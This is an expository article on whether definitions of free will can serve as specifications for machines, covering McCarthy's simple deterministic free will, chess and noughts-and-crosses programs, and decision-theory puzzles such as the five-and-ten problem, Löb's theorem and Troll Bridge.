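# Artificial free will: whether a definition of free will can be turned into a working system

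## From a definition of free will to a specification

Free will is the control over choices and actions that people mean when they say an action is "up to" somebody. Philosophers have disagreed since antiquity about what this control consists of and whether anyone has it. Artificial free will is the same control in a machine. Some researchers think engineers could produce it by using a definition of free will to specify exactly what a free agent must do, then building something that does it. Attempts range from a few lines of mathematical logic to agents that run on language models. Whether any of them can succeed depends a good deal on the starting definition, because some definitions are much more useful to a builder than others.

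### Recognising a thing and making it

A person can often recognise a thing from its definition without learning how to make it. For example, one list of numbers is the sorted version of another if it contains the same numbers and none of them is larger than the number after it. Checking the order of a list of n numbers takes n − 1 comparisons between neighbours. The definition doesn't include a procedure for sorting, and programmers have found many that meet it and produce the same list. One inserts each number into its place among those already in order. Another splits the list in half, sorts each half and merges the two.

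"The largest prime number" has an equally clear meaning: a prime with no prime above it. Candidates can even be tested. The product of all the primes up to and including the candidate, plus one, leaves a remainder of one when divided by any of those primes, so its prime factors must all be larger than the candidate. Every candidate therefore fails, and no engineer can produce a number that meets the definition.

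In computing, a specification states what a system must do or be, precisely enough that the system can be checked against it. An implementation is a mechanism or program that meets the specification. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, the philosopher Raymond Turner holds that a statement becomes a specification when people give it "correctness jurisdiction over an artefact". In his view, people correct a system when it disagrees with its specification, but correct a model when it disagrees with the system it describes.

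Philosophers have mostly treated definitions of free will as models to be revised. When a critic describes a person who fits a definition but is plainly not free, its proposer amends it. Someone trying to build free will has to stop amending the definition at some point and test the machine against it, and a philosopher may reasonably object that the builder stopped too soon.

Turner acknowledges that engineers also revise specifications, either because the system would be physically impossible or too expensive, or because the text misstates what the client wanted. The encyclopedia's example is an app to block annoying calls from call centres. The app is required to keep a blacklist of numbers, update it every few days and reject calls from any number on it. An app could do all of that and still let through calls from a centre that changed its number yesterday. Similarly, if the specification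 for the sorted list left out the words "the same numbers", a program that always returned an empty list would pass the test. Much of the dispute over artificial free will concerns this kind of gap between what a text requires and what people wanted from it.

### The positions in the philosophical debate

Determinism is the thesis that the complete present state of the world and the laws of nature fix exactly one future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causal Determinism* gives a similar loose definition. Physics has not settled whether the thesis is true, since quantum mechanics has both deterministic and indeterministic interpretations. An ordinary computer program is a small example of a deterministic process, because it produces the same output each time it runs from the same state with the same input.

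Compatibilists hold that free will can exist even if determinism is true. Libertarians about free will hold that it cannot, but that people do have free will, so determinism must be false. Sceptics deny that people have free will, and some of them think it impossible whether or not determinism is true. Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, polled 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions. According to the PhilPapers results page for the *Free will* question, 59.16 per cent of its 1,758 respondents accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 18.83 per cent libertarianism and 11.21 per cent "no free will". Compatibilism, the majority view, is therefore also the one that most readily allows a deterministic machine to have free will, though a compatibilist need not think that any existing machine has it.

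Two conditions recur in all these camps. One is alternative possibilities: the agent could have done something other than what it did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Free Will* (2002, updated 2022) describes two readings of this condition. On the conditional reading, a person could have done otherwise if they would have done otherwise had they chosen to. This is compatible with determinism, but it can credit people with a freedom they lack. Luke, for example, is an agoraphobic whose phobia prevents him from even choosing to go outside. It may still be true that he would go out if he chose to, so on the conditional reading he could have gone out. On the categorical reading, a person could have done otherwise if another choice was still possible with everything up to the moment of decision held fixed. This reading correctly implies that Luke could not have gone out, but it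 also implies that if determinism is true, nobody could ever have done otherwise.

A tester can check the conditional requirement by changing the choice a program has stored and seeing whether its action changes to match. A deterministic program cannot meet the categorical requirement, so there is no need to run it to find out.

The other condition is sourcehood: the action originates in the agent. Philosophers who think sourcehood matters more than alternatives often appeal to a kind of case Harry Frankfurt devised in 1969. In one version, a surgeon named Black has secretly put a device in Jones's brain. If Jones shows any inclination to vote for Bush, the device will make him vote for Clinton. Jones decides on Clinton by himself, and the device never activates. He could not have voted otherwise, yet he seems responsible for his vote. Critics answer with a dilemma. If Jones's earlier inclinations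 determine his decision, a libertarian will deny that he is responsible. If they do not, he could still have decided on Bush without first showing an inclination that would trigger the device, so he had an alternative after all.

Compatibilists have tried to describe sourcehood by how a decision comes about. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza require that the process behind the action respond to reasons, meaning that in at least some possible situation where there was sufficient reason to act differently, the same process would have led to a different act. Frankfurt and Gary Watson ask whether the agent identifies with the motive that moved it, which an unwilling addict does not. One could at least look for either property in a machine. Libertarians usually accept a similar condition and add that factors beyond the agent's control must not determine the action.

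### Three definitions as specifications

In *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, John McCarthy (2002), one of the founders of artificial intelligence, proposed a deliberately modest definition, in which an agent exercises free will when it has alternative actions and takes the one whose consequences it apparently prefers. As a specification, this requires a system to represent at least two actions it could take now, work out a result for each, rank the results by its own preferences, and perform the action with the best result. A programmer can implement all of these steps, and McCarthy pointed out that chess programs already carried them out. Checking whether a system meets the specification requires looking inside it, because a system that reacts directly to its situation might take the same actions without comparing results. McCarthy excluded such reactions, which include nearly all animal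 behaviour and much human habit. People plainly meet the specification some of the time. Its loosest term is "prefers", since McCarthy offered no substantial theory of preference and a programmer may therefore use any ranking.

Being the ultimate origin of one's choices is a much more demanding requirement, and the philosopher Galen Strawson has argued that nobody can meet it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the steps of his argument. People act as they do because of how they are mentally. To be ultimately responsible for an action, a person must therefore be responsible for being that way, which means having chosen to be that way for some reason. But the person must also have chosen, for a further reason, to be someone whom the first reason moves, and so on without end. A program that followed these steps would have to call itself before it could return an answer, with no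 case in which it stops. More memory or a faster processor would not help. Humans fail to meet the requirement for the same reason, since they do not begin life by choosing their characters.

Replies to Strawson tend to change the requirement. Alfred Mele argues that freedom belongs primarily to actions and only derivatively to the character behind them, so the question is whether a person has rational control over the choice at hand. Mele and Timothy O'Connor also suggest that freedom comes in degrees and grows as a person's past choices shape what that person is like. A builder could use this, since a learning system's earlier choices can alter its later dispositions. Randolph Clarke's reply, on behalf of some libertarians, keeps more of the original idea. On this view, the agent itself causes the choice, over and above any state or event inside it, and its reasons explain the choice without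 determining it. It is hard to see how anyone would build such an agent, because anything an engineer adds to a machine is one more component with its own states and events, and no obvious test would show that the machine as a whole caused the choice.

The third definition, from Blum and Blum's *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Free Will* (2022), is that free will is "the ability to violate physics." The Blums conclude that no animal or machine has it. They define the exercise of free will separately, as choosing the option one believes most useful, which a machine can do. Like "the largest prime," their definition of free will is clear but nothing satisfies it, at least if a law of nature has no exceptions. The Blums mention Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. A robot made of these cells is possible, but it could never break the rules,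 because everything it does consists of cells following them. The Blums argue that quantum physics does not make free will possible either, since its laws fix exact probabilities and each action is a random draw from those.

An influential argument leads towards this definition, perverse as it may look. Peter van Inwagen reasoned that if determinism is true, our acts follow from the laws of nature and the remote past. Since neither of those is up to us, he concluded, our acts are not up to us either. Doing otherwise would seem to require the power to break a law. David Lewis replied that a person who keeps a hand lowered needs only a much weaker ability, which is to do something such that, if they had done it, a law would have been broken at some point, though not necessarily by them. Critics think this ability is so weak that Luke would count as able to go outside. In *Can AI systems have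 free will?*, the philosopher Christian List (2025) objects on different grounds. A judge deciding whether someone broke a contract freely does not ask whether they could have overruled physics or had controlled everything that formed their character. Definitions with such requirements exclude people as surely as machines, so they cannot help distinguish a premeditated crime from harm done while sleepwalking. List's own definition requires alternative possibilities, goal-directed agency and causal control, which means that the agent's own beliefs, goals or intentions make the difference to what it does.

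A definition can also be too vague to check. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene calls decisions genuinely free when they rest on "a conscious deliberation that proceeds autonomously, without any impediment". Blum and Blum agree, but object that Dehaene doesn't define "conscious deliberation" or explain what an impediment is. Two people inspecting the same program could therefore disagree about whether a deadline, for example, is an impediment. The Blums make part of the definition checkable by treating a deliberation as autonomous when the system decides on the basis of what it knows, even if it knows that it faces pain or death. By this test, someone who hands over a wallet at gunpoint can be deliberating autonomously, though many people would hesitate to say that this person acts freely.

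### Language models and agents

Several recent attempts use large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Such a model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers that together turn an input into an output. Developers first train it to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing, then train it further to give useful answers. When someone types a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next fragment, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. A language-model agent connects such a model to memory, planning steps and tools so that it can pursue tasks. The software gives the model a goal, a record of what has happened so far and a list of available tools, such as a web browser or the controls of a game. The model writes an action, the software carries it out and adds the result to the record,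 and the model writes the next action.

### Choice within constraints

Attempts to build free will in software usually produce choice within constraints, which has two separable parts. One is the option set, meaning the actions open to the system at a given moment, and the other is a way of selecting one of them. McCarthy divides the mechanism similarly, with one part computing possible actions and their consequences and another picking the most preferable. The journalist Albert Yuan, in *The Nature Of Free Will In The Age Of AI*, traces a similar division to William James, who described free will as a spontaneous generation of possibilities followed by a rational selection among them. The selecting process is deliberation if it represents several options and compares them before settling on one. A thermostat does not deliberate, because it switches between two settings by a rule without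 comparing them.

Limits can apply to the set of options or to the selection among them. McCarthy observes that an agent often chooses from a pruned set, having already dropped actions with obviously bad consequences. People describe this kind of pruning when they say that they could do something but "really can't". The Blums describe a limit on selection. In their design for a machine mind, many small processors submit weighted items of information to a competition for the machine's attention. An engineer could add a processor whose items carry infinite weight. Whenever the machine tried to do something forbidden, this processor would win and the machine would seize up, like Robby the Robot in the film *Forbidden Planet*. The Blums deny that deliberation is autonomous when an outside operator controls the machine's decisions in this way. They would presumably object less to pruning that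 the machine does for itself. Black's device in Jones's brain is harder to classify, because it removes an option without Jones noticing and then does nothing.

For any system claimed to have free will, one can ask which definition the builder used, what mechanism the builder made, whether the mechanism meets the definition, and what critics say is missing. If a critic doubts that a chess program really compares the consequences of its moves, reading the code will settle the question. But a critic who accepts that it does may still say that this only imitates free will. That is a disagreement about the specification, so reading the code will not resolve it.

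## McCarthy's program that compares the consequences of its actions

McCarthy reached his definition of free will through a practical problem. In the early 1960s he was planning the Advice Taker, a program that would decide what to do by reasoning, and in *Situations, Actions, and Causal Laws* (1963) he gave it a formal theory of situations and actions to reason with. Such a program compares the results of the actions it can take, but if it is deterministic, it will only ever take one of them, and it is unclear in what sense it "can" take the others. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969), McCarthy and Hayes looked for an exact sense of "can" that a program could use and that was compatible with the program being deterministic.

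### What a deterministic machine can do

McCarthy and Hayes pictured the world as a set of connected machines. Each has a state and sends signals to some of the others, and its next state depends on its present state and the signals it receives. To find out what one machine can do, they imagined cutting the wires that carry its outputs and feeding in other signals. The machine can bring about a condition if some sequence of signals on those wires would eventually make the condition true, whether or not the machine would actually have sent them.

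Their example has three machines, each starting in state 0. At every step, machine 2 adds to its state the signal from machine 1 and twice the signal from machine 3. Machine 1 sends a 2 at the first step and a 1 at every later step, while machine 3 sends only zeros. Machine 2 therefore goes from 0 to 2, then to 3, 4 and so on, skipping 1. Machine 1 can put machine 2 in state 1, because sending a 1 at the first step would have done so. Machine 3 cannot, because machine 1's first signal raises machine 2 to at least 2 whatever machine 3 sends, and machine 2's state never goes down. In *Free Will - Even for Robots*, McCarthy (2000) returned to this example and summed up machine 1's position as "I can, but I won't", a phrase he credited to Sarah McCarthy at age four.

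Whether a person can do something depends on where one cuts. If the cut is at the person's joints, the person can jump over a building, since some sequence of joint movements would achieve it. A cut between the spinal cord and the muscles accounts for muscle weakness, but still implies that anyone can ride a unicycle, since the right nerve signals would do it. McCarthy and Hayes also imagined an "organ of will" that passes decisions to the rest of the brain. With a cut there, someone who doesn't know the President's private telephone number cannot dial it. They thought all these senses of "can" were useful and saw no reason to pick one. But the definition has the same trouble with Luke, the agoraphobic, as the conditional reading of "could have done otherwise", because any cut between his phobia and the door implies that he can go out.

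The definition also makes a machine's abilities depend on its position, so any other machine with the same connections could do the same things, whatever was inside it. Abilities depend too on how one divides the world into machines. McCarthy and Hayes imagined a Martian who looks at a room full of people and counts all the heads as one machine and all the bodies as another. They defended the ordinary division into people and things, whose parts exchange only a few different signals, with a counting argument. They argued that very few large systems can be divided in this way, so a system with one such division is very unlikely to have another.

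### Two formulas and greedy John

McCarthy used the situation calculus, a logical language that he and Hayes had developed, to represent choosing among possible actions as well as having them. A situation is the complete state of the world at an instant, and Result(a, s) is the situation that follows if someone does action a in situation s. An agent in s usually has several possible actions, so several situations could follow s. To specify which one does, McCarthy used Occurs(e, s), which means that event e actually happens in s, so the next situation is Result(e, s).

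For an actor with two possible actions, a1 and a2, the theory consists of two formulas, given here with their brackets tidied:

Occurs(Does(actor, Choose(actor, a1, a2, s)), s)

Choose(actor, a1, a2, s) = if Prefers(actor, Result(a1, s), Result(a2, s)) then a1 else a2

The actor does whatever Choose returns. Choose returns a1 if the actor prefers the result of a1 to the result of a2, and otherwise it returns a2.

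McCarthy's example is "greedy John". In situation S0, John can do A1, which leads to S1, where he has 2 million dollars, or A2, which leads to S2, where he has 1 million. He prefers situations in which he has more money, so Prefers(John, S1, S2) is true, Choose returns A1, and it follows that A1 occurs. If the two sums were equal, the condition would fail and John would do A2, because the formula ends in "else a2". Barry Kort had described a similar mechanism on the mailing list AIList Digest (1988), with one part to list actions, another to evaluate their outcomes and a third to toss a coin to break ties.

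The facts about John's money don't determine what he does, because they allow two futures. Adding the two formulas leaves only one. John never ends up in the future where he has only 1 million, but he has to represent it in order to reject it. A process with one possible future therefore uses a theory that allows many. McCarthy thought this also explained why people feel free, since they can observe in themselves the stage when they have identified their options but not yet chosen one.

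If S0 is the complete state of a deterministic world, it already fixes which action John will take, and it is hard to see what the result of the other action could be. McCarthy's answer, one of four claims he made for the theory, is that the situations an agent computes are rough descriptions of the world rather than full states, and a rough description of the present leaves more than one action open. McCarthy and Hayes had given the example of a Mr Smith who considers selling his car for $250. He can't work out how he would feel afterwards or how soon he would get back to his office, but he can work out enough to refuse. Greedy John's descriptions are rougher still, since they contain only his wealth. The claim seems right for any agent of limited size, but McCarthy admitted that it leaves unsolved the large problem of deciding what such a description should contain.

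The description should perhaps leave out the choice itself. According to David Sher in the same issue of AIList Digest, the computer scientist Drew McDermott had argued that a planner whose model of the future already includes its own actions has nothing left to plan. Sher objected that chess players model their own later moves, as in "if he moves there, I will take the knight". He suggested that people feel free when these imperfect predictions about themselves turn out wrong.

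### "Could" as a step in a search

McCarthy wrote that the "choice system" of Gary Drescher, an artificial intelligence researcher, corresponds "pretty well" to his own definition. Drescher contrasts choice machines with situation-action machines. In *Pulling Our Own Strings*, an interview with Reason, the philosopher Daniel Dennett explained that a situation-action machine follows a list of rules such as "in situation X, do A". A choice machine works out what would happen if it took each of its options, then picks one based on the value it assigns to their outcomes.

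In a talk, Drescher (2009) described an agent in a simulated world where a program determines everything that happens. The agent has fruit on one side and a cliff on the other. It works out that moving one way would get it the fruit and moving the other way would send it over the edge, so it moves towards the fruit. It avoids the fall because it considered what would happen. One objection is that this isn't a choice, since the outcome was certain all along. Drescher answered that adding up a list of numbers really takes place even though the sum is certain too. Tom Clark's 2006 review of Drescher's book *Good and Real* quotes a similar comparison to a motor, which really exerts force although its motion is predetermined. These comparisons show that the process takes place, but a libertarian can accept that and still deny that the process is a free choice.

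Drescher also raised a difficulty that McCarthy's formulas don't address. An agent needs to know what would be true if it took a given action, and Drescher thinks this includes more than the action's effects. His example is a property that the universe had a billion years ago if, and only if, its state then leads by physical law to his right hand being up now. If he raises his hand, the universe had that property. Raising his hand didn't cause the property, yet he claims as much choice about the property as about the hand. Van Inwagen had argued that our acts are not up to us because the past is not. Drescher in effect reverses the inference, concluding that some facts about the past are up to us because our acts are. McCarthy's Result gives only the situation that follows an action, so it doesn't represent this choice about the past. Drescher acknowledged that he had no full theory of how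 actions are related to such facts.

*Possibility and Could-ness* (2008), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, uses search to explain the word "could". It starts from a simple planning program with an initial state, a goal and a set of actions. The program marks its basic actions as available and adds anything that follows from an available action to a growing collection of reachable states. Similarly, someone who knows the way from San Jose to San Francisco, and from there to Berkeley, can mark Berkeley as reachable without setting off. On Yudkowsky's account, "I could do it" is how this mark feels to a human planner, and people go wrong when they take it for a feature of the outside world. When they hear that the world is deterministic, they conclude that every action but one is impossible, which conflicts with a search that has marked several as available.

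Unlike the 1969 definition, this depends on a robot's information, which may be wrong. Suppose the robot has a locked door recorded as unlocked. Its planner marks the next room as reachable, so the robot will plan as though it could go there. On McCarthy and Hayes's definition it cannot, because no sequence of outputs would get it through the door. A builder needs the planner's marks so that the robot can make decisions, and needs the facts about the door to correct those marks.

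Yudkowsky accepted that someone "could", in his sense, jump off a cliff even if it is physically impossible that they will choose to. But then the same answer applies to a person with no wish to jump and to Luke in front of his door, and most people would want to treat the two differently.

### Having more choices, and wanting fewer

McCarthy also tried to define when one situation leaves a person freer than another. Situation s1 is at least as free as s2 if every condition achievable by a single action from s2 is also achievable by a single action from s1. Someone who drives to work instead of cycling can shop on the way home, and someone who escapes from Cuba has more choice of what to read and say. McCarthy remarked that East Germany denied its citizens choices, not the sort of free will that some people hope to find in quantum mechanics.

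The definition does not rank many pairs of situations, because each may offer something the other lacks. The comparison also depends on which conditions one counts. If "arriving home by bicycle" is among them, the person who took the car is no longer at least as free as the cyclist. Because the definition considers only single actions, it ignores anything that takes two steps to achieve.

A person usually wants more choices, and an agent could be built to prefer actions that lead to freer situations. Ordinary chess programs score moves one at a time without evaluating the set as a whole, but human players call a position "cramped" when it has few moves that aren't disastrous, and they try to cramp their opponents. McCarthy thought a program as strong as Deep Blue, the IBM program that defeated world champion Garry Kasparov, would probably need this more elaborate kind of choice if it had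 only a millionth of the computation.

People sometimes want fewer choices. McCarthy's examples include burning one's bridges and promising to love until death. He suggested that a person may fear that their preferences will change, or that the commitment may bring a benefit now. A promise is worth more to the other party if it is hard to break. McCarthy found it too difficult to formalise the conditions under which people want fewer choices. His formulas have no term for an agent's future preferences, so they cannot represent an agent that distrusts them.

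### The same moves from a table

McCarthy also claimed that effective AI systems will have to identify and reason about their choices once they go beyond what situation-action rules can achieve. As evidence, he cited chess programs, which usually list the legal moves, try and score each one, and play the highest-scoring one. He therefore credited them with simple free will.

McCarthy suggested noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) as an easier case, and a programmer wrote a program to play it for a blog post, *7 McCarthy Papers in 7ish Weeks #5 & #6* (2012). The program lists its own possible moves and its opponent's, and labels each with one of three "beliefs": it is going to win, its opponent is, or nobody is. It then takes the move with the best rank, choosing at random if it expects no winner. It was meant to reason like the programmer's six-year-old daughter, who had just learned the game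 and looked only one move ahead. When the program failed to block a winning move, the programmer could see that it held the false belief "No one is going to win" and fix the fault.

The program ranks "I am going to win" first and "My opponent is going to win" second, above no winner. That would be a perverse preference among outcomes. It makes sense only if the second label marks a square where the opponent threatens to win, which the program should therefore occupy. If so, the program ranks actions rather than outcomes, and it does not quite fit the formula for Choose. McCarthy considered a looser version of the theory with preferences between actions, but he doubted it because he couldn't see how to represent such preferences except through the situations the actions lead to.

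Noughts and crosses has so few positions that a programmer could also store the right move for each one in a table. A program that looked up its moves in this table could play exactly like one that compares consequences, but McCarthy denied that it would have free will, because it compares nothing. He gave the real example of Ken Thompson's programs, which used tables to play chess endings with five or fewer pieces. Ned Block used an imaginary giant table in a similar argument about intelligence.

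One reason to treat the two players differently, even though they make the same moves, is that they would need different changes if the rules changed. If three in a row lost instead of won, the program that looks ahead would need only a new ranking of outcomes, while someone would have to rewrite the other program's table. Somebody or something also had to work out the moves in the table, usually by comparing consequences. Yudkowsky argues that a decision algorithm can't save effort by directly outputting the only action it could possibly output. The table seems to do this, but only because another process compared the consequences beforehand.

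McCarthy conjectured that any successful program for the full game of chess must look ahead, because he thought tables were infeasible for more than five pieces. Programmers have since computed tables for up to seven pieces, still far fewer than the thirty-two at the start of a game. A neural network trained to go straight from a position to a good move is a greater challenge to the conjecture, because it stores no table and need not compare results. It is much harder to tell whether such a network contains a comparison somewhere among its numbers than whether a hand-written chess program does, so it is also harder to say whether the success of trained networks supports McCarthy's claim or undermines it.

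### An experiment for apes

McCarthy also claimed that experiments could show whether an animal has simple free will, and he proposed one with an ape. The ape can push a lever left or right to knock a prize off a shelf on one side or the other, and a baffle then deflects the prize either to the ape or to a rival. The ape can see the whole apparatus. With a single baffle, it might just learn which way to push for each setting, without predicting anything. McCarthy therefore suggested six baffles with two settings each, which makes 64 combinations. If an ape trained on 32 of them could get the prize on the other 32 without further trial and error, he thought it would be reasonable to conclude that the ape could predict the bounces.

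McCarthy only proposed this experiment, and hoped that someone who worked with apes would try it. The layout would need care, because if the last baffle alone decided where the prize went, the ape could learn a rule for that baffle. An ape that guessed would also succeed on about 16 of the 32 new settings. Even a perfect score would not show that the ape compares two consequences, as the formula for Choose does. If one of the two pushes always works, the ape only has to predict where a push to the left would send the prize, and push right whenever the prize would go to the rival.

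McCarthy's proposed frog experiment is a better test of comparison. It supposes that part of a frog's brain responds to the taste of a fly in its mouth, and responds in the same way, but weakly, when the frog only sees the fly. If the frog saw two flies, and this area responded to each in turn before the frog consistently took the tastier one, McCarthy would give up his "prejudice" that frogs only react. The experiment would test whether the frog's brain represents the results of both choices, as the definition requires.

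### What the theory leaves out

The most contentious of the four claims is that the theory captures the most basic feature of human free will. McCarthy acknowledged that the theory does not require an agent to know that it has free will or be able to talk about it, and that it does not cover games in which the best strategy is to choose at random with certain probabilities. He left praise and blame for later because they require a notion of good and bad actions. But he noted that an old legal test for insanity, whether the accused was "unable to understand the nature and consequences of his acts", uses essentially his own criterion.

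Given these omissions, McCarthy can say that he has described one ingredient of free will, but two kinds of case cast doubt on whether it is the basic one. An unwilling addict and a person who hands over a wallet at gunpoint may both compare results and act on the stronger preference, so they satisfy his formulas even though they don't seem to act freely. Skilled action raises the opposite problem. McCarthy noted that people often practise in order to replace comparison with an automatic response, so a trained driver who brakes in time is not using free will in his sense, although few people would say that the braking wasn't up to the driver. List does not attribute free will to chess programs.

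McCarthy (2006), in *The Philosophy of AI and the AI of Philosophy*, held that it is legitimate to ascribe free will to a machine when doing so "expresses the same information about the machine that it expresses about a person". When people say that a woman sold her house of her own free will, they usually mean that nobody forced her and that she can answer for the sale. Nobody means that about a chess program's choice of move, so McCarthy's rule seems to rule out ascribing plain "free will" to the program. The rule does allow "simple deterministic free will", because for both the program and the woman the phrase means that they compared at least two results and took the one they preferred.

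## A program that can prove what it will do: the five-and-ten problem

Greedy John could compare his two actions because McCarthy gave him a theory that contained an outcome for each. A more capable program would have to work out the outcomes from what it knows about the world, which includes the program itself. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, point out that to evaluate an action it won't take, a deterministic program must describe a world in which it takes that action, even though its code and inputs determine that it won't.

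Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, contrast two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. To him the game is a function that turns button presses into pictures, so he can look for the input with the best output, and he never has to think about himself because he isn't in the game. Emmy is inside the world she is trying to influence. Which action she takes is one more fact about that world, and if she knows enough she can work it out before she acts. The five-and-ten problem is their main example of the trouble this causes. An agent that cares only about money can take a five-dollar note or a ten-dollar note, and it has the complete source code of itself and its world:

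```
Agent A():
    for a limited time, look for proofs of statements of the form
        "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y"
        where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10
    if some proof has x greater than y, return 5
    otherwise, return 10

World U():
    if A() = 5, return 5
    if A() = 10, return 10
```

The agent chooses between five and ten dollars and receives the amount it picks. It takes the ten unless it can prove that taking the five pays more. If its search for a proof runs long enough, the agent always takes the five, even though the five pays less.

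### Löb's theorem and the spurious proof

The result depends on two pieces of logic. In most formal systems, "if P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. Logicians call this material implication. Such a statement is true whenever P is false, so "if Paris is in Spain, then two is an odd number" is true.

Löb's theorem concerns formal systems that can prove statements about their own proofs, such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Löb showed in 1955 that if such a system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", it can also prove S.

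Let S be the statement "if the agent takes the five, the world pays 5, and if the agent takes the ten, the world pays 0".

1. Suppose that S has a proof.
2. Given enough time, the agent finds it. In S, x is 5 and y is 0, so the agent returns 5.
3. The world then pays 5, so the first half of S is true.
4. The agent does not take the ten, so the second half of S is an implication whose first part is false. It is therefore true as well.
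5. So if S has a proof, S is true. This reasoning used only the code of the two programs, and the agent's formal system can carry it out too.
6. By Löb's theorem, S has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the five.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent rejects the ten because it has proved that the ten would pay 0, and it can prove this only because it rejects the ten. The argument is circular but valid. When the noughts-and-crosses program played badly, its programmer could find a false belief and correct it, but this agent has proved nothing false. It can also prove the sensible statement "if the agent takes the ten, the world pays 10", which follows from the world's code alone. That statement is consistent with the proof that the ten would pay 0, as long as the agent does not take the ten.

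The code does treat the notes differently, since the agent takes the five if it finds a proof and the ten by default. A more even-handed agent could accept the first proof it finds about what both notes pay, then take the better one. Its choice would depend on the order of its search. If it tried short proofs first, it would take the ten here, because the sensible proof is very short. But *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), a forum post that credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem, shows that this doesn't always work. If the world does a long calculation before paying out the ten, the sensible proof has to follow the calculation and becomes longer. The spurious proof can ignore that part of the program, so it stays about as short as before, and the agent may find it first.

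### The empty "if"

Since the agent will not take the ten, "if it takes the ten, it gets a million dollars" is also true as a material implication. On a day when Luke, the agoraphobic, stays indoors, "if he goes out, he will enjoy the walk" and "if he goes out, he will turn into a bird" are both true in this sense. So the conditional reading of alternative possibilities cannot use material implication. It needs a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened, which can be false even when the action is not taken.

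The agent that takes the five arguably meets McCarthy's specification for simple free will, since it derives a result for taking each note and acts on its preference. McCarthy could reply that Result is meant to give what would follow from an action, so the agent has not derived a result for taking the ten. That seems right, but a builder then needs a way to calculate what would follow, and the definition doesn't provide one.

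People have no difficulty taking the ten. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that someone who is certain to take it might make an odd prediction about taking the five, such as "I'd have to be blind". That prediction does no harm, because the five still looks worse. The agent gets stuck because its absurd prediction is about the ten, which is the better choice.

### Playing chicken with the universe

One repair is to stop the agent from proving what it won't do. Vladimir Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) describes an agent that does this with an extra step devised by Vladimir Nesov. (UDT is updateless decision theory, which recommends whatever policy would have looked best before the agent learned anything about its situation.) Before comparing its options, the agent checks whether there is a proof that it will not take some action. If there is, it takes that action immediately.

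Under this rule, if the formal system proved that the agent doesn't take the ten, the agent would take it, and the system would have proved something false. A system that proves only truths therefore can't prove that the agent doesn't take the ten. It also can't prove that taking the ten pays 0, because it can already prove that taking the ten pays 10, and together the two statements would imply that the agent doesn't take it. That leaves only the sensible statements, so the agent takes the ten.

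The agent's action is as determined as before. Slepnev's model also gives the agent an oracle, an imaginary device that can determine whether any statement has a proof, and he remarks that this puts determinism "just out of the formal system's reach". The agent's own theory cannot rule out either action, although only one can happen. One commenter on the post wondered whether an agent that made itself incomprehensible to itself would be a "formalization of free will by an act of then-mysterious free will". A libertarian would presumably say no, since the agent has only lost the ability to prove which action it will take. It lost that ability because of a rule someone wrote into its code, whereas the limit on self-prediction that the physicist Seth Lloyd derived is general.

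Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, proved that a class of simple agents that know the order in which they search need a rule of this kind. The only search order guaranteed to lead to the best action starts by checking, for every action, whether there is a proof that it yields the highest possible payoff. This has the same effect as Nesov's rule, because an agent that could prove it would not take an action could also prove that the action yields the highest payoff, and would take it. Benson-Tilsen still found the rule unsatisfactory, because it makes the agent undermine its own self-knowledge, the agent might delete it if it could edit its own code, and it adapts badly to agents that reason with probabilities.

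*Troll Bridge*, a forum post that credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, describes a worse problem. An agent gains 10 by crossing a bridge and 0 by staying put. If the agent crosses for a "dumb reason", a troll will blow up the bridge and the agent will lose 10. In the version with probabilities, the agent takes any action to which it assigns probability zero, and the troll counts crossing because of this rule as dumb. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing leads to the explosion but crosses anyway. It cannot have crossed because crossing looked better, so it must have followed the rule, and the troll blows up the bridge. So if crossing provably leads to the explosion, it does lead to the explosion. By Löb's theorem, there is then a proof that crossing leads to the explosion, and the agent never crosses. It is certain of the explosion, so it would refuse to cross even if it stood to lose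 only a millionth of a point.

A commenter replied that this reasoning can sound sane, since an agent that would cross only if its logic had failed should perhaps expect the worst from crossing. The answer was that a chess player has to work out where a move leads before deciding that only a lunatic would play it. Otherwise the player may reject a good move as insane when it looks insane only because the player avoids it. This order of deliberation seems right, but a programmer would still need a way to enforce it.

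### Trying actions at random

An agent that reasons with probabilities meets the five-and-ten problem in another form. To find the probability of a payoff given an action, it divides the probability that both happen by the probability of the action. If it is certain that it won't take the action, it has to divide zero by zero.

A little uncertainty about its own hardware isn't always enough to save an agent from this problem, though some people suggest that real agents escape it because they can never be quite certain what their hardware will do. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, an agent is confident that it will take the left path unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits. It therefore associates the right path with damaged circuits, expects disaster there, and goes left. The agent can now calculate a value for going right, but it bases that value on what would cause it to go right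 instead of on what the right path is like.

A stronger measure is to make the agent occasionally act at random, so that it can learn from experience what each action pays. If it tossed a coin between the notes in 2 per cent of rounds, it would take the five in 1 per cent of all rounds and lose an average of five cents a round. The agent also needs many similar rounds, and it must be unable to predict when it is about to act at random. Otherwise, it might treat those rounds as a special case and learn nothing about the others.

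An action can also have different consequences when it is a rare accident than when it is a habit. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying to be a security guard, where the interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer may not foresee a single random theft, or may not think it worth punishing, so the agent learns that stealing benefits it. If the agent then made stealing its policy, the interviewer would see this and reject it.

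A troll can punish exploration too. According to *Troll Bridge*, one kind of agent that both learns and reasons about proofs might cross safely for a long time, then discover the proof and stop. *Musings on Exploration* replies that someone could devise a similar trap for almost any agent, so the example is a poor argument against exploration in particular.

### Cutting the action off from its causes

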